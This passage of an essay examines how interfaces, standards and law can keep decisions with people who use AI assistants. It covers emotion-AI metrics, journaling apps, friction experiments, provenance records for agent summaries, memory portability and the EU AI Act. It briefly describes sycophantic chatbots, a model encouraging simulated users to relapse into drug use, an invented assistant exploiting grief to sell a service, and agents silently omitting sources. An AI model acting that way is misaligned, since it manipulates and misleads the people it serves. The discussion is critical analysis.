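An assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where he had lost out, but the user then reached her goals less often. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to whoever has less power. With one setting of its parameters, if the siblings can each choose between two outcomes, nothing the assistant does for the sister can make up for taking away her brother's choice.

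None of these measures covers where a person's goals come from. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid the question because people's goals change and are hard to identify. Sharma and colleagues, who studied the Claude conversations, consider acting on one's own values central to empowerment, and hold that each person has to discover those values for herself. Months of one-sided verdicts from an assistant could change which options the woman wants, even if she still has every option she had before.

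She may also lose her new abilities if she loses the assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system plan as if it might start acting at random, or even against her, at any moment. It would then have a reason to teach her how to arrange her father's transport herself.

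## What can interfaces, standards and law do to leave the decision with the person?

Better training can make an assistant more honest, but the person using it has no say in how developers train it. She can act only through the interface, for example by correcting what the system has inferred about her or checking its sources. Technical standards and law help determine whether companies have to give her those options.

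### The final interpreter of one's own emotions

In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, R. S. Kim describes a job candidate who was scored low on "enthusiasm" by an automated video interview. The candidate said she had been nervous and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

In a 2026 paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, Kim defines affective sovereignty as the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim turns this right into design rules for emotion AI, which infers feelings from faces, voices, text or bodily signals.

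In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim describes the right as a procedural standing: a system may suggest a reading or even give a warning, but being accurate does not entitle it to decide what the person feels. People have this right even if they don't always know what they feel. A label such as "sadness: 0.94" shows which category the model scores highest, and the model's training data may hide real disagreement. If people were evenly split between "angry" and "worried" for a message, three randomly chosen annotators would still all give the same label a quarter of the time.

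Kim's framework adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions, one for contradicting the person's own report and one for influencing their emotions through coercion or deception. Suppose a woman writes that she is tired, and the system is 90% sure that she is angry. A wrong reading has a penalty of 1, and asking her has a penalty of 0.3 because it takes up her time. Without the added penalties, recording anger has an expected penalty of only 0.1, so the system does that. If contradicting her adds 0.5, the total rises to 0.6 and the system asks her instead.

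But with an override cost of only 0.1, the system would still record anger. Whoever sets the costs decides how much her word counts, so she has less protection than "final interpreter" suggests. The framework also includes a machine-readable contract with firmer rules, which can switch off emotion inference in some settings, limit how often the system interrupts, and list the emotions it may ask about.

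Three metrics are meant to let auditors check the result:

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive Override Score | How often the system contradicts the person's own report | She writes that she is tired, and it records anger |
| After-correction Misalignment Rate | How often it repeats a mistake after a correction | She corrects the label, and it records anger again the next day |
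| Affective Divergence | The gap over time between the emotions it infers and those she reports | It infers anger in half of her messages, and she reports anger in a tenth |

In a simulation, these safeguards reduced the override score from 32.4% to 14.1% and the rate of repeated mistakes from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system also handed about 70% of decisions to the simulated user, which Kim regards as respectful rather than inefficient.

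Handing decisions to users lowers the override score almost automatically, because a system that asks users doesn't contradict them. If the original system never asked, and the score is a share of all decisions, handing over 70% of decisions at random would have cut the score to about 10%. If the score covers only the decisions the system still made, the readings behind those decisions did come closer to what users reported.

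A simulation without people can show that the costs and rules change the program's behaviour as intended, but not whether people would answer so many questions thoughtfully or press whatever made the questions go away. Kim planned a study with 48 participants but had not yet run it when the paper appeared.

A sycophantic chatbot would get a perfect override score because it never contradicts anyone. The metric therefore makes sense only for claims about the person's own feelings. For example, the woman has the final say on whether she was angry with her brother, but not on whether he was selfish.

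The metric is also unsettled. In the essay *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim defines it as the share of turns in which the system offers an emotional interpretation before the user has, and credits the same drop to a notice and an opt-out. The essay also points out that the score misses replies that return the user's words in a more polished and confident form. Such replies made up 36.3% of chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs from people who reported harm. If the woman writes "I was cross, I think, or maybe worried about Dad", and the chatbot replies that she was angry because she loves her father, the reply removes her doubt without contradicting her.

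### Six journaling apps

People who write about their feelings in a journal may not have settled on an interpretation yet, so an app can easily supply one. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, propose five principles for such tools, drawing on Aristotle and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. They compared six apps by using them and reading their documentation:

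| Principle | What it requires | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | The person starts the reflection and supplies its meaning | Day One offers templates with little AI; Mindsera generates mood scores such as "25% stress and 75% frustration" |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Support fits the person's state and recedes when they want to be alone with their thoughts | Replika adapts to mood and past conversations; Wysa follows a fixed structure |
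| Reflective ambiguity | Several interpretations stay open | Mindsera and Rosebud show a summary as soon as the person finishes writing |
| Transparency of mediation | The person can see how the AI reached its interpretation | Mindsera introduces its AI features but does not explain how they reach an interpretation |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | The tool supports the person's values and growth over time | Mindsera tracks recurring topics; Wysa redirected a user with ongoing stress to a gratitude list |

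The principles can conflict. An app that adapts to someone's state needs a lot of personal data, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and one that connects this month's entries with last year's has to keep the old ones. Transparency may also be less effective than expected, since telling people that a verdict came from an AI did not weaken its influence in the quarrel experiments.

The researchers also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to always or mostly start reflecting by themselves. Eleven wanted the final say on what the app recorded but were open to suggestions, and five wanted no AI input at all. Everyone found it helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for example with a prompt, and 15 found it helpful when AI condensed one.

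When asked what an app should do after misreading an entry, 11 respondents wanted an easy way to correct it, and nobody chose a follow-up question. This suggests that users may not welcome a system that refers 70% of its decisions to them, although such a system asks before it makes a mistake rather than after. The survey is too small to settle whether they would, and it measured only preferences. No one has yet tested whether an app that follows the five principles leaves its users better able to interpret their own lives.

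### Making people think first

An interface can also leave more of the decision to the person by making the AI's answer harder to accept. Designers call such obstacles friction. A cognitive forcing function is friction that requires some thought, for instance by withholding the AI's recommendation until the user has answered.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early experiment with 199 online workers, found that forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the most effective versions. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

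The question an interface asks people can also affect how well they catch an AI's errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to answer what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who identified assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered what-if questions, but did not do significantly better than the control group. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

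The accuracy results also conflict. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw data but the least accurate after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Its adjusted odds of a correct assessment were 0.45 times those of the control group, which would turn a 50% chance into 31%. The adjusted ranking of all four groups is the reverse of the raw one. A coding error may have caused the reversal, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the prompts.

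Thinking before using a chatbot also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. Those who began without the chatbot wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had only 10. People's assessments of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they may not notice when starting with the chatbot helps or hurts them. Someone who has to answer the hospital within five minutes might be worse off with an interface that makes her draft a reply first.

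In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short texts: one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. In one version, people had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. In another, the chatbot replied only with questions. A third blurred the reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys at once.

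All six made the work more demanding and took longer on average than writing without AI. They also increased people's sense that the text was their own, which averaged 2.0 on a five-point scale with the ordinary chatbot, about 3.0 when people drafted an answer first, and about 4.3 when the chatbot only asked questions. But having to hold down four keys also raised it to about 3.0, and one participant said of a version that kept hiding the reply, "I just wrote it myself." Friction can evidently increase people's sense of ownership by making the AI so tiresome to use that they do the work themselves.

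The results for memory were different. After a break, people scored 0.38 out of 1 for recalling what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for what they had written alone. The question-only chatbot raised recall to about 0.78, but drafting first did not improve it significantly. Some people also got around the obstacles. When the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant padded a prompt with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text.

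*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious current proposal, called scaffolded cognitive friction. Several AI agents would present conflicting arguments, with one acting as devil's advocate, and the user would have to judge between them. The agents would need to differ substantially, since copies of similar models might only appear to disagree. For the woman, one agent could make the best case for her brother, though it would still have only her account to work from.

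Xu and colleagues have not tested this. They predict that moderate friction will help, but that too much will overwhelm people and lead them to defer to the AI. They also warn of decision fatigue, especially among people with cognitive decline or little digital experience. They would require friction in fields such as medicine and the courts, and prohibit it for simple look-ups and for emergencies in which a delay could kill.

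They propose finding the right amount for each user by adjusting it in real time, using signals such as eye movements and pupil size to estimate how hard the person is thinking. This would require a system meant to protect people's independence to monitor their bodies.

Their view of success is also paternalistic. They consider it a fundamental failure when someone accepts the AI's output with a single click, even if the output is correct. But a person can have good reasons to accept an answer quickly, such as long experience with the system or a more important problem to think about. Friction that she can't turn off overrides her judgement about where to spend her effort. She could instead choose friction in advance for certain subjects, for example by asking the chatbot to present her brother's side whenever she complains about him. This would respect her authority, but people who are happy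 with flattery may never turn it on.

### Records of what an agent changed

People can judge an AI's summary better if they can compare it with the original. *Cognitive Sovereignty (CS)* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a technical format for this. It shares its name with Konigsberg's account of authorship but concerns AI agents that select, summarise or rewrite web content before a person sees it. The proposal is an Internet-Draft dated 18 July 2026, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Reilly submitted it as an individual, no IETF working group has adopted it, and it expires in January 2027.

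Each summary would come with a record of the sources the agent consulted, including those it didn't use, and what it did with them, such as summarising, translating, ranking or removing material. The record would also contain fingerprints, which are codes computed from a text that change if anyone alters it. Software on the reader's side could then make four checks:

1. It compares the summary's fingerprint with the one in the record, to make sure that they belong together.
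2. It retrieves the sources, from an archive if necessary, and checks their fingerprints.
3. It checks that the agent's published policy matches the one named in the record.
4. It looks for the record in a log that the operator has time-stamped using the Bitcoin blockchain, which makes later tampering detectable.

Suppose an agent tells the woman that the hospital offers patient transport but leaves out that only wheelchair users qualify. All four checks would succeed, because they don't test whether the summary is faithful. But the record would show that the agent had summarised a page, and she could open the original within two clicks and find the condition. The fingerprints could also help an assistant recognise that two summaries came from the same page and should not count as independent evidence.

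Reilly acknowledges that the format cannot prove a summary faithful, but argues that it makes undetectable deception impossible. That claim is too strong, because none of the checks would reveal a page that the agent read but left off the list, even though anyone can compare the summary with the sources that are listed. The record is also little help with a verdict on the quarrel, because the brother's account is missing.

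Permanent records also create a privacy problem. Operators could correct a published record only by adding a new one, which stops them from rewriting history. But as Reilly notes, the choice of sources can reveal facts about the reader. Although the draft bans the recipient's personal data from the records, a list of pages about dementia and power of attorney could still reveal a lot about the woman's family to anyone who linked it to her, and she could not have it erased.

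So far, the only known implementation is Reilly's own.

### Memory and the cost of leaving

A record of sources would not show the woman what her assistant has stored about her. ChatGPT lets users read and correct a summary of its memories, but a correction helps only if it lasts. An assistant that draws its memories from old chats may infer "brother is unreliable" again after she deletes that memory. Kim's measure of mistakes repeated after a correction could test for this. In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim also suggests checking whether people can restrict emotionally significant memories, set them to expire or delete them.

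Automatic expiry would suit stored remarks about a family quarrel, because something said in anger may become misleading within months and few people will go back to delete it. Wysa avoids this problem by keeping each session separate, but its users have to explain their situation again every time.

The same trade-off affects people who want to change assistants. The longer the woman has used one, the more she would have to explain to another, so she might stay with an assistant she no longer trusts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive certain personal data in machine-readable form and pass it to another provider. According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, the right covers what a person has provided, including data from their use of a service, but not what the company has inferred from that data. She could therefore take her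 messages to a new assistant, but perhaps not the old assistant's conclusions about her family.

That may be an advantage. If she transferred the line about her brother without the conversation behind it, the new assistant might treat an old inference as an established fact. If the transfer kept the source of each memory, she or the new assistant could reconsider that memory. Moving only her preferences, such as how much detail she likes, would be safer still.

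### What EU law counts as prohibited manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies if an AI system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
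- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, a company can break the rule without intending the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices note that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

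Ordinary flattery will usually fall outside the ban. If the chatbot tells the woman she was right and she puts off ringing her brother for a week, its praise may have affected her decision, but the harm is unlikely to be significant. It would also be hard to prove that she would otherwise have rung him. It might also be difficult to call the praise "purposefully manipulative" if it was a by-product of training on many people's ratings.

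The result could differ if the chatbot encouraged someone to start taking drugs again, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users. The likely harm would be serious, and a pattern of targeting vulnerable people would be evidence of a manipulative technique. Harm to others also counts, so the brother's interests could matter even though he never used the chatbot.

Klenk's test of indifference to reasons covers more, because it doesn't require harm. A chatbot that praises people because praise earns thumbs-ups could fail that test and still be legal.

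In the invented case of the care company, the assistant exploits the woman's grief for her mother to sell her a transport plan. That looks manipulative, but a small monthly fee may not count as significant harm under the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may protect her better, because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits aggressive practices that lead consumers to buy things they would not otherwise have bought. One factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it probably would not apply when an assistant gives a verdict on a family quarrel without selling anything.
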